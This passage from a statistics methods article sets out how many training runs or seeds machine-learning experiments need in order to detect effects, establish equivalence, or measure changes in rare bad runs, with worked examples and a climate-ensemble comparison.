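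In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) found that extra testing helps more with some measures than with others. Reveron-Fonseca trained two kinds of small agent, one with a memory and one without, to find a red ball on a grid, using 30 seeds for each kind, and then tested every trained agent three more times. Evaluation noise made up 25% of the variance in the gap between agents with the same seed. Detecting a five-point gap in final success with 80% power would take 43 pairs of runs with one test per agent, 36 with three, and about 32 with unlimited testing.

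A pass-or-fail measure of whether a run had learned the task was much noisier. A run passed if its success rate reached 75% in two successive tests during training, so a run near that threshold could pass or fail by luck. Repeating the tests changed the result for 8 of the 30 agents with a memory. Evaluation noise made up 76% of the variance. With three times as many tests, detecting a ten-point difference in the pass rate required 46 seeds instead of 93.

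For some language models, sampling more answers barely helps. Chang and colleagues estimate a standard deviation of 2.7 points between pretraining runs and 2.1 between post-training seeds, but only 0.15 from sampling answers. A larger test set would help far more with Jordan's image classifiers, because nearly all of their measured variance was evaluation noise.

Confidence intervals that ignore $\sigma^2$ can be much too narrow. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) simulated two training methods with no true difference and calculated 95% intervals by resampling the test items while keeping the trained models fixed. When the seed had a large effect, these intervals contained the true difference only about 53% of the time. Training more runs did not help, because the intervals narrowed as fast as the error shrank.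 Resampling the runs as well raised coverage to 94–95% with five to eight runs per method.

When all runs answer the same prompts, as they usually do, the investigator should replace $\sigma^2+v$ in the formula with the observed variance across runs, which already includes whatever noise affects the comparison. Knopov and Shvai show how adding $v$ again inflates the number of runs required, using 25 separately pretrained copies of the language model BERT that judge whether film reviews are positive. On 82% of the test sentences, all 25 copies were right, so their scores differed much less than independent errors would imply. The usual binomial formula gave a $v$ 3.6 times the observed variance, and adding it would have raised the number of runs required per method from 5 to 20.

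The smaller figure applies only to claims about those prompts. In the grid experiment, estimating the gap to within five points took 21 pairs of runs for the fixed set of 64 maps, but 178 pairs for a claim about new maps. For a claim about new maps, testing on more maps would be better than adding runs.

### A calculation based on three runs

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* applies the formula to its 35-billion-parameter model, which the researchers had fine-tuned to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. All three answered the same questions, so this figure already includes the evaluation noise. For the largest effect under study, 6.3 points, the calculation is

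$$n = \frac{2 \times 4.4^2 \times (1.96 + 1.28)^2}{6.3^2} \approx 10.2,$$

or 11 runs per arm after rounding up. An effect of 3.2 points would need 40. These figures are for 90% power, and 80% would take 8 and 30. The researchers could not afford even the 11.

Three runs are also too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably. If scores follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Using those limits in the formula, detecting the 6.3-point effect could take anywhere from 3 to about 400 runs per arm. The bell curve assumption is doubtful, since two of the scores are almost equal and the third is nearly eight points lower. The researchers suspect an occasional failure mode, but three runs are too few to distinguish that from ordinary scatter.

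They did find one effect on accuracy by pooling 15 runs from the whole project. Six runs trained only on examples with written-out reasoning averaged 73.6, while nine others trained first on such examples and then on a mixture that included ordinary conversations averaged 66.7. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, groups of this size have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6.9. The difference was statistically significant ($p$ = 0.0008), but the runs also used different versions of the training data. Comparing only runs that shared a version gave $p$ = 0.125, though so few such comparisons were possible that $p$ could not have fallen below 0.06.

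*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) did a similar calculation for a speech model, using six seeds to estimate the variance. The number of seeds required ranged from 1 to 94, depending on the measure and the size of the effect. The paper treats these counts as accurate only to an order of magnitude and describes 94 as "more than anyone will train". For one measure, the number required fell from five to one when the speech data increased from 460 to 960 hours, so a variance estimated for one training recipe may not apply to another.

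### What small samples do to a test

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) introduced power calculations for training seeds to reinforcement learning. At the time, researchers in the field often compared algorithms on five seeds or fewer. The paper opens by comparing two supposedly different algorithms that control a simulated running robot. Both were the same program, but with five seeds each, their results differed significantly ($p$ = 0.031).

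In another example, Colas and colleagues compared two versions of an algorithm. Five runs of each gave a difference of 1,382 points of reward, which was not significant ($p$ = 0.1). From the standard deviations of those runs, they calculated that a one-sided test had a 51% chance of missing a true effect of this size. Ten runs per arm would cut that chance to 19%, and when they trained ten, they found a clear difference ($p$ = 0.0037). The two-sided formula above gives 12 runs per arm.

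The formula treats the variance as known, but the investigator has to estimate it from the same few runs. A $t$-test allows for this by raising the cut-off, for example from 1.96 to 2.31 standard errors with five runs per arm, but the bootstrap does not. Colas and colleagues repeatedly divided runs of a single algorithm into two arms, so any difference a test detected was a false alarm. With five runs per arm, a bootstrap test at the 5% level gave a false alarm about 10% of the time. The rate for Welch's $t$-test, which allows the arms to have different variances, was only slightly above 5%. They advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

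A small pilot experiment can also make the main experiment too small. Detecting an effect of 0.9 standard deviations in a known direction with 80% power takes 17 runs per arm. If the pilot estimate of the standard deviation is 40% too low, the calculation gives only 7 runs per arm, and the power is slightly under 50%. An estimate from five pilot runs is at least that far too low about one time in six. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and then more runs in the main experiment than the calculation gives. Feng and colleagues trained 20 runs in their entire main experiment.

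### Why a non-significant difference does not show equality

Developers often want to show that a change has no important effect, for instance that a safety intervention leaves a model's skills intact. A non-significant result cannot show this, because conventional $p$-values can be evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it, as Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*. For example, the comparison of the two algorithm versions was not significant with five runs, but ten runs showed a clear difference.

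An *equivalence test* asks whether any difference is too small to matter in practice, which *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes as often the more meaningful question. The investigator first chooses a margin $\delta$, the smallest difference that would matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends fixing it before the experiment. The hypothesis to reject is now that the true difference is at least $\delta$ in one direction or the other. With a measured difference $D$, the investigator calculates

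$$T_- = \frac{D + \delta}{\text{SE}}, \qquad T_+ = \frac{D - \delta}{\text{SE}}$$

and concludes that the arms are equivalent if $T_-$ is significantly above zero and $T_+$ significantly below it. With each test at the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$.

Knopov and Shvai adapted this procedure to training runs. If the true difference is zero, the number of runs per arm is

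$$n = \frac{2(\sigma^2+v)(z_{\alpha} + z_{\beta/2})^2}{\delta^2}.$$

The formula has $z_\alpha$ because each test is one-sided, and $z_{\beta/2}$ because the measured difference can cross the margin on either side. For 80% power, $n$ is about $17(\sigma^2+v)/\delta^2$. Showing that an effect is smaller than $\delta$ therefore takes about as many runs as detecting an effect of size $\delta$.

Their case study is Knopov's earlier comparison of two ways to train an image model that can also detect unfamiliar images. The score is the probability that the model ranks an unfamiliar image as stranger than a familiar one, averaged over five test sets. One method scored 0.6998 and 0.7047 in its two runs, and the other scored 0.7003 and 0.7155. The means differ by 0.006, which is within the margin of 0.01, but the 90% confidence interval extends well beyond it, from −0.032 to +0.043.

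With two runs per method and the observed standard deviation of 0.008, the experiment had about a 3% chance of showing equivalence, even if the methods were identical. The formula gives 11 runs per method for 80% power, and a correction for small samples raises this to 12. Halving the margin would raise it to 45. If the true difference equalled the observed one, the original margin would require about 42 runs per method. All these figures depend on a standard deviation estimated from four runs. Even if both methods have the same variance, the true requirement could be anywhere from 4 to about 430 runs per method, rather than the 12 calculated above.

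A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. When Knopov and Shvai compared two learning rates on a sentence-reasoning task with 25 pairs of runs, accuracy differed by 0.40 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 0.28 to 0.52. The interval excludes zero but lies well within a margin of one percentage point.

### A check on a thousand seeds

The run-count formula assumes that the mean of several runs roughly follows a bell curve. Knopov and Shvai tested it on a public collection of 1,000 small image classifiers that differed only in their seed. The accuracies had a standard deviation of 1.36 points and a long lower tail, with the worst run about eight points below the median. They repeatedly drew two groups of runs from this collection, so the true difference was zero, and counted how often the test found the groups equivalent.

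With a margin of 1.73 points, the formula gives 12 runs per group and a predicted success rate of 83%. The actual rate was 79%. Predictions were accurate to within five percentage points whenever the groups had at least five runs and the predicted power was at least 20%. Knopov and Shvai therefore recommend at least five runs per group, even when the formula gives fewer. They also shifted one group by exactly the margin, which made any finding of equivalence an error. These errors occurred at most 5.5% of the time.

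These calculations used the standard deviation of all 1,000 runs, which no real experimenter would know. When the estimate came from a pilot of five runs per method and the final test used fresh runs, the success rate fell from the intended 80% to 66%, and to 60% with a margin of one point. About two thirds of the pilots led to too few runs. Small samples underestimate variance more often than they overestimate it, and ten pilot runs include none of the worst 5% of seeds 60% of the time.

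A standard remedy is to replace the pilot variance $s^2$ with an upper confidence bound. For 80% confidence, the bound is

$$s_U^2 = \frac{\nu s^2}{\chi^2_{0.2,\nu}},$$

where $\nu$ is the number of pilot runs minus the number of arms, and $\chi^2_{0.2,\nu}$ is the 20th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom. Ten pilot runs in two arms give $\nu = 8$ and multiply the variance by 1.74. This raised the success rates to 80% and 78%. It also raised the average total number of runs, including the pilot, from 34 to 50 for the wider margin and from 77 to 121 for the narrower one. Although this evidence comes from a single collection, the problem is worse for smaller pilots. For the three Greek runs, $\nu$ is 2, the bound multiplies the variance by about 4.5, and the requirement for the 6.3-point effect rises from 11 runs per arm to 46.

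An upper bound offers little protection if the pilot misses a rare kind of run. Suppose an intervention makes 5% of runs lose 50 points of accuracy and leaves the others unchanged. The mean falls by 2.5 points, but 77% of experiments with five runs per arm include none of the affected runs. If the other runs vary little, nearly all of those experiments would wrongly find the arms equivalent to within one point. Knopov and Shvai warn that rare failures can produce false findings of equivalence far more often than the chosen error rate allows, and treat the frequency of such failures as a separate quantity to estimate.

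## How many runs does it take to detect an effect on rare failures?

An intervention can make bad runs rarer in three ways. It can turn some of them into ordinary runs, lower the failure rate of every run, or reduce the spread of failure rates across runs without changing the mean. These effects change different statistics and need different tests. In the hypothetical example below, a bad run is one that fails on more than 10% of prompts.

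| | Failure rates | Mean | Standard deviation (points) | 95th percentile | Share of bad runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 90% of runs at 2%, 10% at 20% | 3.8% | 5.4 | 20% | 10% |
| Fewer bad runs | 98% of runs at 2%, 2% at 20% | 2.4% | 2.5 | 2% | 2% |
| Lower rate in every run | 90% of runs at 1.5%, 10% at 15% | 2.9% | 4.1 | 15% | 10% |
| Narrower spread | 90% of runs at 3.3%, 10% at 8.3% | 3.8% | 1.5 | 8.3% | 0% |

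Comparing means would miss the improvement in the last row, where the bad runs have disappeared, and counting bad runs would miss the improvement in the third row, where every run has become safer.

### Fewer bad runs

Let $\pi_0$ be the share of bad runs without the intervention and $\pi_1$ the share with it. Each run is either bad or not, so the observed share among $n$ runs has variance $\pi(1-\pi)/n$. Putting this variance into the calculation for means gives the number of runs per arm:

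$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\left[\pi_0(1-\pi_0)+\pi_1(1-\pi_1)\right]}{(\pi_0-\pi_1)^2}.$$

For 80% power at the two-sided 5% level, the squared factor is 7.85. The formula assumes the observed shares follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when bad runs are few. Krishnamachari recommends Fisher's exact test for such sparse tables. This test holds the total number of bad runs fixed and calculates how often chance would split them between the arms at least as unevenly as observed.

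| Share of bad runs without the intervention | With it | Runs per arm, formula | Runs per arm, Fisher's exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 17 | 23 |
| 10% | 1% | 97 | 106 |
| 10% | 5% | 432 | about 465 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1,057 | about 1,090 |

Fisher's exact test needs more runs because it can produce only certain $p$-values, and the largest one below 5% is often well below 5%. With the 17 runs per arm in the first row, it would have 63% power instead of 80%, and with the 97 in the second row, it would have 75%.

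The number of bad runs in the untreated arm matters more than the total number of runs. To detect a tenfold reduction, that arm has to contain about 11 bad runs on average, whether they make up 10% of runs or 1%. Detecting a halving takes about 47, and detecting complete elimination takes about eight. For recipe B, where one run in a hundred is bad, detecting complete elimination requires about 790 runs per arm. For the hallucination detector based on RoBERTa-large, which fell below the bar in 12 of 59 runs, it requires about 39.

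Large effects on common failures can be detected with a feasible number of runs. Choi and colleagues compared two ways of fine-tuning the language model Mistral-7B that differed in several settings, including the learning rate and the length of training. With one, 21% of runs failed, and with the other, 2% did. For a true difference of that size, the formula gives 41 runs per arm.

Testing for many kinds of failure at once increases the number of runs needed to detect an effect. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (2026) tested whether the probability that fine-tuning makes a model forget a given fact stays within a calculated bound. Because it tested 64 facts, it divided the significance level by 64 to limit false alarms (the Bonferroni correction). For a fact with a bound of 5%, the test then detected a violation only if the model forgot the fact in at least eight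 of the 32 test runs. It had 80% power only when the true probability of forgetting was at least 30%. With a single fact and no correction, forgetting in five of the 32 runs would be significant, and the test would reach 80% power at a true probability of about 20%.

### The smallest p-value a design can produce

In some experiments, no possible result would be significant. Suppose the two arms have $n$ runs each and $k$ runs are bad, all of them in the untreated arm. If the intervention does nothing, the probability of this split is

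$$\binom{n}{k}\bigg/\binom{2n}{k},$$

and doubling it gives the two-sided $p$-value. With ten runs per arm, four bad runs against none give $p$ = 0.087, and five against none give $p$ = 0.033. The experiment therefore needs at least five bad runs in the untreated arm. If the treated arm has one bad run, the untreated arm needs seven. Even when an intervention cuts the share of bad runs from 50% to 10%, this design has only 30% power. If it cuts the share from 10% to zero, the power is about 0.2%.

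Paired designs have a similar limit. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences within pairs by size and compares the ranks of the positive and negative ones. With $n$ pairs, its smallest two-sided $p$-value is $2 \times (1/2)^n$, which occurs when every pair favours the same arm. For five pairs this is 0.0625, as Mahmood, Xu and colleagues (2026) note for their five seeds in *Longer Records, Broader Invariance*. They treat agreement across seeds as a consistency check and base their statistical conclusions on other data. The simpler sign test, which uses only the direction of each difference, has the same minimum, which *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) gives as 0.25 for three seeds and 0.0156 for seven. Either test needs at least six pairs without ties to reach significance at the 5% level.

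A test that can produce a very low p-value does not necessarily have high power. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) reports a mistake of this kind in its own draft, which had described the smallest p-value possible with eight test cases, 0.0078, as a statement of power. Power also depends on the size of the effect. Suppose each case favours the better method with a certain probability and is otherwise a tie. Eight cases then give 14% power if that probability is 50%, and the probability must be about 80% to give 80% power.

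The same calculation applies to pairs of training runs. If 10% of untreated runs are bad and the intervention prevents all of them, a pair shows a benefit only when its untreated run is bad, and the other pairs are ties. With eight pairs, the chance of a significant result is about one in 40,000.

A $p$-value at the minimum also does not show how large the effect is. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used a permutation test to compare misalignment scores between groups of four or five reinforcement learning runs. The test calculates the difference in means for every possible way of dividing the runs between two groups. Two comparisons gave $p$ = 0.008, the smallest value possible for the test. The minimum occurs whenever every run in one group scores above every run in the other, so a gap ten times as wide would have given the same $p$-value.

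The $t$-test has no such minimum, but with few runs it can detect only very large effects. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) calculated the smallest effects that its one-sided tests on three pairs of seeds could detect with 80% power. They ranged from 7.8 to 36.4 percentage points, depending on how much the differences varied between pairs. With a correction for six comparisons, the range was 19.3 to 89.7 points.

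### A lower failure rate in every run

If an intervention makes every run somewhat safer, the number of failures in each run contains more information than a count of bad runs. Suppose each run answers the same number of fresh prompts and fails on $\mu$ of them on average. If all runs had the same low failure rate, the counts would follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The negative binomial model allows true failure rates to vary between runs, which adds a second term:

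$$\text{Var}(X) = \mu + \phi\mu^2.$$

The dispersion $\phi$ is the between-run variance of the failure rate divided by the square of its mean. If $\phi$ is 1, the standard deviation between runs equals the mean. We assume that the true rates follow a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with a single long tail.

Because the intervention multiplies failure rates, the natural measure of its effect is the logarithm of the ratio of the two means. The logarithm of an average over $n$ runs has variance of about $\text{Var}(X)/(n\mu^2)$, which equals $(1/\mu+\phi)/n$. Adding the variances of the two arms and solving for $n$ gives

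$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\left(\frac{1}{\mu_0}+\frac{1}{\mu_1}+2\phi\right)}{\left(\ln(\mu_0/\mu_1)\right)^2}.$$

More prompts raise $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ and so shrink the first two terms, but they do not affect $2\phi$. The table gives the runs per arm needed to detect a halving of the failure rate with 80% power:

| Dispersion $\phi$ | 1 expected failure per untreated run | 10 expected failures | Unlimited prompts |
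|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 66 | 22 | 17 |
| 2 | 115 | 71 | 66 |

Going from ten expected failures per run to an unlimited number saves only five runs per arm when the dispersion is 2, but it cuts the number of runs needed by more than half when the dispersion is 0.1. The smallest entries are rough because the formula assumes that the average of a few skewed counts follows a normal distribution.

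Ignoring dispersion can produce false alarms. With ten expected failures and a dispersion of 2, the variance is 210, which is 21 times the Poisson value, so the true standard error is 4.6 times the one a Poisson test uses. At the 5% level, a Poisson test comparing two identical recipes would give a significant result about two thirds of the time.

Three runs of the released recipe for *ufakzeka-1*, trained on identical data, failed 3, 9 and 18 times in 50 trials on a test its report calls the identity gate. The mean is 10 and the variance is 57, which implies a dispersion of about 0.47. Three runs of the next recipe failed 46, 30 and 59 times on the same kind of test, which implies a dispersion of about 0.08. With ten expected failures per run, detecting a halving of the failure rate would take 21 runs per arm if the dispersion is 0.47 and 8 if it is 0.08. Three runs per recipe are too few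 to show whether the recipes really differ in dispersion.

The formula also assumes that the intervention scales every run's failure rate by the same factor. This is reasonable when failure rates vary smoothly across runs, but not when runs fall into two clusters. In recipe B, where only one run in a hundred fails at all, the dispersion is 99, and detecting a halving of the failure rate would take over 3,200 runs per arm. Testing whether bad runs fail less often takes far fewer runs if only the bad runs in each arm are compared. With about 300 runs per arm, each arm has a 95% chance of including at least one bad run, and a thousand prompts are enough to distinguish a failure rate of 10% from one of 5%. But this comparison is fair only if the intervention does not change which runs become bad, and a single bad run per arm is enough only if all bad runs are alike.

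### A change in a high percentile

An investigator who has no natural threshold may prefer to compare a high percentile of the two arms. Let $x_q$ be the true $q$-quantile of failure rates. Among $n$ runs, the share at or below $x_q$ averages $q$ and has variance $q(1-q)/n$. If this share differs from $q$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the sample quantile misses $x_q$ by about $\varepsilon/f$, where $f$ is the density of the distribution at $x_q$. The variance of the sample quantile is therefore about

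$$\frac{q(1-q)}{n f^2}.$$

High percentiles are hard to estimate because few runs fall near them, so $f$ is small. The table compares this variance with that of the mean, $\sigma^2/n$. Each entry is the number of runs that a quantile comparison needs for every run in a comparison of means, if both are to detect a shift of the same size:

| Percentile | Bell curve | Bell curve, quantile calculated from the fitted curve | Exponential distribution |
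|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 90th | 2.9 | 1.8 | 9 |
| 95th | 4.5 | 2.4 | 19 |
| 99th | 13.9 | 3.7 | 99 |

Detecting a ten-point shift in the mean admission rate on Countdown takes 54 runs per arm. If the rates followed a bell curve, detecting the same shift in the 95th percentile would take about 240 runs per arm, and in the 99th about 750. An exponential tail is more realistic for rare failures, and with one, detecting a shift in these percentiles takes a far larger multiple of the runs needed for the mean.

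Fitting a bell curve and calculating the percentile as the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation takes considerably fewer runs. But the reduction comes entirely from assuming the curve's shape. A change confined to the worst 1% of runs would barely move the fitted curve.

The variance formula is also unreliable when runs form two clusters. The density between the clusters is close to zero, so the formula gives a very large variance. If exactly 5% of runs are bad, the sample's 95th percentile falls in the good cluster in some experiments and in the bad cluster in others. Counting the bad runs avoids this problem.

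If a percentile across trained models is unstable, the remedy is more runs. Krishnamachari advises stabilizing a 99th percentile by collecting more observations within each run rather than adding runs, but that advice is for percentiles of events inside a run, such as the delays of individual jobs in a computer system.

### A narrower spread

When an intervention leaves the mean unchanged, the investigator can compare the standard deviations of the two arms, $s_0$ and $s_1$. The logarithm of their ratio behaves better in small samples than the ratio itself, because halving and doubling are then equally far from zero. The variance of the logarithm of a sample standard deviation is about $(\kappa-1)/4n$, where $\kappa$ is the kurtosis, a measure of how much extreme values contribute to the spread. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. In that case, with a small correction for sample size,

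$$\text{SE}\left(\ln\frac{s_1}{s_0}\right) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}, \qquad n \approx 1 + \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2}{(\ln r)^2},$$

where $r$ is the true ratio of the standard deviations. Detecting a halving of the spread takes 18 runs per arm, a reduction by a third takes 49, and a reduction by a fifth takes 159.

Feng and colleagues measured an effect of this kind when they added their penalty for drifting from the starting model on failed answers. In 20 matched pairs of runs, the standard deviation of the admission rate fell from 0.189 to 0.089. The logarithm of the ratio was −0.75, with a 97.5% confidence interval from −1.42 to −0.23. For 20 runs per arm, the bell-curve formula gives an interval from −1.26 to −0.24, which is close to the measured interval at the upper end but understates the uncertainty at the lower end. The mean admission rate rose from 0.626 to 0.684. In an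 unpaired comparison of means, the standard error of this difference is about 0.047, so the rise would not have been significant.

If admission rates were normally distributed in both arms, the model would admit fewer than 40% of its failures in about 12% of unpenalised runs, compared with fewer than 0.1% of penalised runs. Detecting this difference by counting the runs below 40% would take over 60 runs per arm, while comparing standard deviations would take about 15.

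But a standard deviation can also fall because the mean has moved. Rates cannot go above 1, so runs that all admit most of their failures have little room to differ. In the 7-billion-weight version of the experiment, the penalty raised the mean admission rate from 0.32 to 0.80 and cut the standard deviation to 32% of its original value. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on the logit scale, which stretches the ends of the range. On that scale, the standard deviation fell to 24% of its original value, so the runs had become more alike and not just closer to the limit. With a broader definition of an admission, switching to the logit scale raised the corresponding figure from 30% to 40%.

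Rare bad runs make the comparison of spreads unreliable. If 10% of runs form a bad cluster and the others are nearly identical, the kurtosis is about 8, and detecting that the spread has halved takes about 3.6 times as many runs as it would if the results followed a bell curve. A more serious problem is that small samples often contain no bad runs, and their standard deviation is then far too small. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* reports that three seeds made the variance look close to zero when it was not.

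Choi and colleagues found the same problem in 36 fine-tuning recipes, each run 59 times. They tested a rule that approves a recipe if its mean score minus two standard deviations is above the required level. The rule approved 11 recipes using all 59 runs and 16 using only the first five, so it was more lenient with less evidence.

### Thresholds and continuous scores

Classifying runs as good or bad discards information about how good or bad they are. If an intervention shifts a whole bell curve of failure rates, comparing means requires far fewer runs. In the Countdown example, suppose a run counts as bad if it would fall among the worst 10% of untreated runs. The ten-point shift then reduces the share of bad runs from 10% to 3.4%. Detecting that reduction takes about 220 runs per arm, four times as many as comparing means. For small shifts, counting runs beyond a threshold takes as many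 runs as comparing the matching percentile. That is about 4.5 times as many as comparing means if 5% of runs exceed the threshold, and 14 times as many if 1% do.

In the grid experiment by Reveron-Fonseca, about ten pairs of seeds were enough to detect a ten-point gap in the average success rate. Detecting a ten-point gap in the pass rate, which is noisier, took 93 pairs. This comparison overstates the advantage of using the average success rate, a continuous score, because the two gaps are different effects. A ten-point rise in average success could move many agents across the pass threshold or none.

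The continuous score loses its advantage when the intervention acts only on a separate cluster of bad runs. Suppose the failure rates of ordinary runs have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, bad runs fail 20 percentage points more often, and the intervention cuts the share of bad runs from 10% to 1%. The mean failure rate falls by only 1.8 points, which is hard to detect given the variation among ordinary runs. Comparing means takes 175 runs per arm, while counting the runs above a threshold halfway between the clusters takes 110, even allowing for a few misclassified runs.

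The threshold can decide the result. Choi and colleagues calculated upper limits on the share of runs that score below a given threshold, and checked whether each limit was at most 10%. Their DeBERTa-v3-base recipe passed with a threshold of 0.60 but not with 0.70. An investigator who sets the threshold after seeing the scores can therefore often determine the conclusion.

### Where comparing means misleads

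Comparing mean scores can show whether an intervention changes the rate of bad runs only if that rate changes with the mean. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, 27 of the 36 recipes had a mean score above the required 0.70, but in 15 of those 27, more than one run in ten scored below 0.70.

An intervention can also lower the mean failure rate while making bad runs more common. Suppose that 90% of untreated runs fail on about 5% of prompts and the other 10%, the bad runs, fail on about 30%. With the intervention, 85% of runs fail on about 1% of prompts and 15% fail on about 30%. The mean failure rate falls from 7.5% to about 5.4%, although the share of bad runs rises from 10% to 15%. With 278 runs per arm, a comparison of means has an 80% chance of finding a significant improvement. An 80% chance of detecting the increase in bad runs requires 683 runs per arm.

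Rank tests, which researchers often choose because they do not assume a bell curve, make this problem worse. The Mann–Whitney test compares the ranks of runs in the two arms and, as Krishnamachari explains, tests whether values in one group tend to be larger than in the other. In the example, a randomly chosen treated run has a lower failure rate than a randomly chosen untreated one about 85% of the time, so about 11 runs per arm would usually give a significant result in favour of the intervention. That result would be correct about typical runs, but the number of very bad models would still have increased by half.

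The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares whole distributions, but Krishnamachari notes that it is less sensitive in the tails. Colas and colleagues advise against using it to compare algorithms because a significant result does not establish which one is better.

Discarding failed runs before the comparison can hide an effect. If an intervention makes 5% of runs crash and the experimenter drops those runs as technical faults, the remaining runs may look the same in both arms. Krishnamachari recommends writing down in advance the rules for excluding runs, reporting the number of excluded runs, and treating the crash rate as one of the results.

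### Why significant effects from small experiments are too large

An experiment with too few runs usually misses the effect. When it does find one, it usually overestimates it, because only a large measured difference can pass the significance test. Let $\Delta$ be the true effect and SE the standard error of the estimate. Ignoring the small chance of a significant result in the wrong direction, the average estimate among significant results is

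$$\Delta + \text{SE}\cdot\frac{\varphi(c)}{\text{power}}, \qquad c = z_{\alpha/2} - \frac{\Delta}{\text{SE}},$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve. The table uses the complete calculation, which includes results in the wrong direction:

| Power | Average size of significant estimates, relative to the true effect |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 1.4 times |
| 20% | 2.3 times |
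| 10% | 3.7 times |

At 10% power, about one significant result in 22 also has the wrong sign.

If an intervention raises the Countdown admission rate by ten percentage points and is tested with five runs per arm, the standard error is 11.7 points, so the power is at most 14%. Only a measured difference of at least 23 points is significant, and significant estimates average about 29 points, nearly three times the true effect. The overestimate can be even larger for counts of bad runs. With ten runs per arm, a significant result on Fisher's test requires at least five bad runs in one arm if there are none in the other, a difference of 50 percentage points. If the intervention reduces the share of bad runs from 10% to zero, every significant result in its favour overstates the effect at least fivefold.

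Feng and colleagues reported an example of this pattern. Their reinforcement learning penalizes a failed answer by making every part of it less likely, including any admission of failure. In a pilot experiment, they exempted the admission from this penalty. In all three pairs of runs, the model trained with the exemption admitted failure more often, by 0.194 on average (95% interval 0.017 to 0.372). In new experiments on the same task, the average gain was 0.052 with 15 pairs and 0.045 with 20, and neither was significant. On the shortest-path task, the average change was −0.006 with 20 pairs.

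The pilot was probably lucky both in its average gain, which was about four times the later ones, and in how close together its three differences were. If the published intervals come from ordinary $t$-tests, the differences had a standard deviation of about 0.07 in the pilot, compared with about 0.30 and 0.22 in the two later experiments on the same task. With only three pairs and a spread that large, a gain of 0.194 would have been far from significant. The later experiments do not rule out a small benefit, since their intervals extend up to 0.218 and 0.149.

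Overestimating an effect can also make the next experiment too small. If the standard deviation of the differences is 0.25, detecting a gain of 0.194 with 80% power takes about 13 pairs, but detecting a gain of 0.05 takes about 200. A researcher who plans a replication around the pilot's estimate will therefore probably miss a real but smaller effect. Planning for the smallest effect that would matter in practice avoids this problem, because that effect size does not depend on the pilot's estimate.

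## How does an ensemble of runs separate an intervention's effect from seed noise?

Comparing one model that received the intervention with one that didn't can't show whether they differ by more than the seed alone would produce. Sellam and colleagues pretrained 25 copies of the language model BERT with the same recipe but different seeds, and scored their gender bias. Two of the copies scored 0.368 and 0.571, a significant difference ($p$ = 0.009). They then tested an intervention on all 25 copies, and it lowered the average score by 0.162, less than the gap between those two.

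An *ensemble* is a set of runs of one recipe, treated as a sample of all the runs that recipe could produce. (The word can also mean a group of models whose predictions are combined.) An investigator can compare one ensemble with the intervention to another without it. The spread within each ensemble shows how much runs of the same recipe differ, and the investigator judges the difference between the two ensembles against that spread. If an intervention raised every run's admission rate in the main Countdown experiment by ten points, a randomly chosen treated run would still score below a randomly chosen untreated one about 35% of the time, but comparing the averages of 54 runs per ensemble would usually reveal the improvement.

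The same reasoning applies to bad runs, though some statistical methods handle them much better than others. For example, suppose that four of 20 runs without an intervention are bad, and none of 20 runs with it are.

### The comparison with climate ensembles

Climate scientists have a similar problem, because the climate would vary from decade to decade even if greenhouse gases stayed constant. They run one climate model many times with the same emissions, starting each simulation from a slightly different state of the atmosphere, and the simulated weather soon diverges. The average over these simulations is the standard definition of the forced response, the part of the change caused by outside influences such as greenhouse gases (*Disentangling Forced and Internal Climate Variability in Single Realizations*, 2026). The spread between simulations measures natural variability (*Capturing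 Aleatoric Uncertainty in Climate Models*, 2026).

Researchers can estimate how emissions change the odds of an extreme event by counting how often it occurs in the simulations under different levels of greenhouse gases. Some changes stand out from natural variability much sooner than others. According to *The role of internal variability in global climate projections of extreme events* (2022), natural variability is the main source of uncertainty about temperature extremes only in the near term, but it remains the main source for extreme rain and snow throughout the century. In most regions, the change in precipitation extremes does not exceed natural variability until the 2070s.

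Climate ensembles commonly have 30 to 100 members. *How large does a large ensemble need to be?* (Milinski, Maher and Olonscheck, 2020) found that measuring variability takes more members than measuring the forced response, which is the average response to an external change, and that detecting a change in variability takes the most. Similarly, measuring the variability across seeds usually takes more training runs than measuring an intervention's average effect, and detecting a change in that variability takes the most.

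Unlike a training run, each member of a climate ensemble gives many chances to observe a rare event. The ensemble in *Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty in Climate Models* has 50 members, which give 1,500 simulated years for a 30-year period, so an event with a 1% chance each year would occur about 15 times. Simulated weather gradually loses its dependence on the starting state, so one long simulation passes through many kinds of year. In contrast, 50 training runs of a recipe that produces bad runs 1% of the time have only a 39% chance of including even one. Testing the same models for longer would not add any bad runs, because each model keeps the weights that its seed led to.

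In another respect, training runs are easier to study than the climate, because a developer who can afford more of them can sample their actual distribution directly. *Disentangling Forced and Internal Climate Variability in Single Realizations* notes that scientists observe only one real climate and cannot rerun it, so a simulated ensemble may be wrong about the real world if the climate model is wrong.

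### Permuting the arm labels

If an intervention does nothing, it makes no difference which runs carry the label "treated". The permutation test uses this fact:

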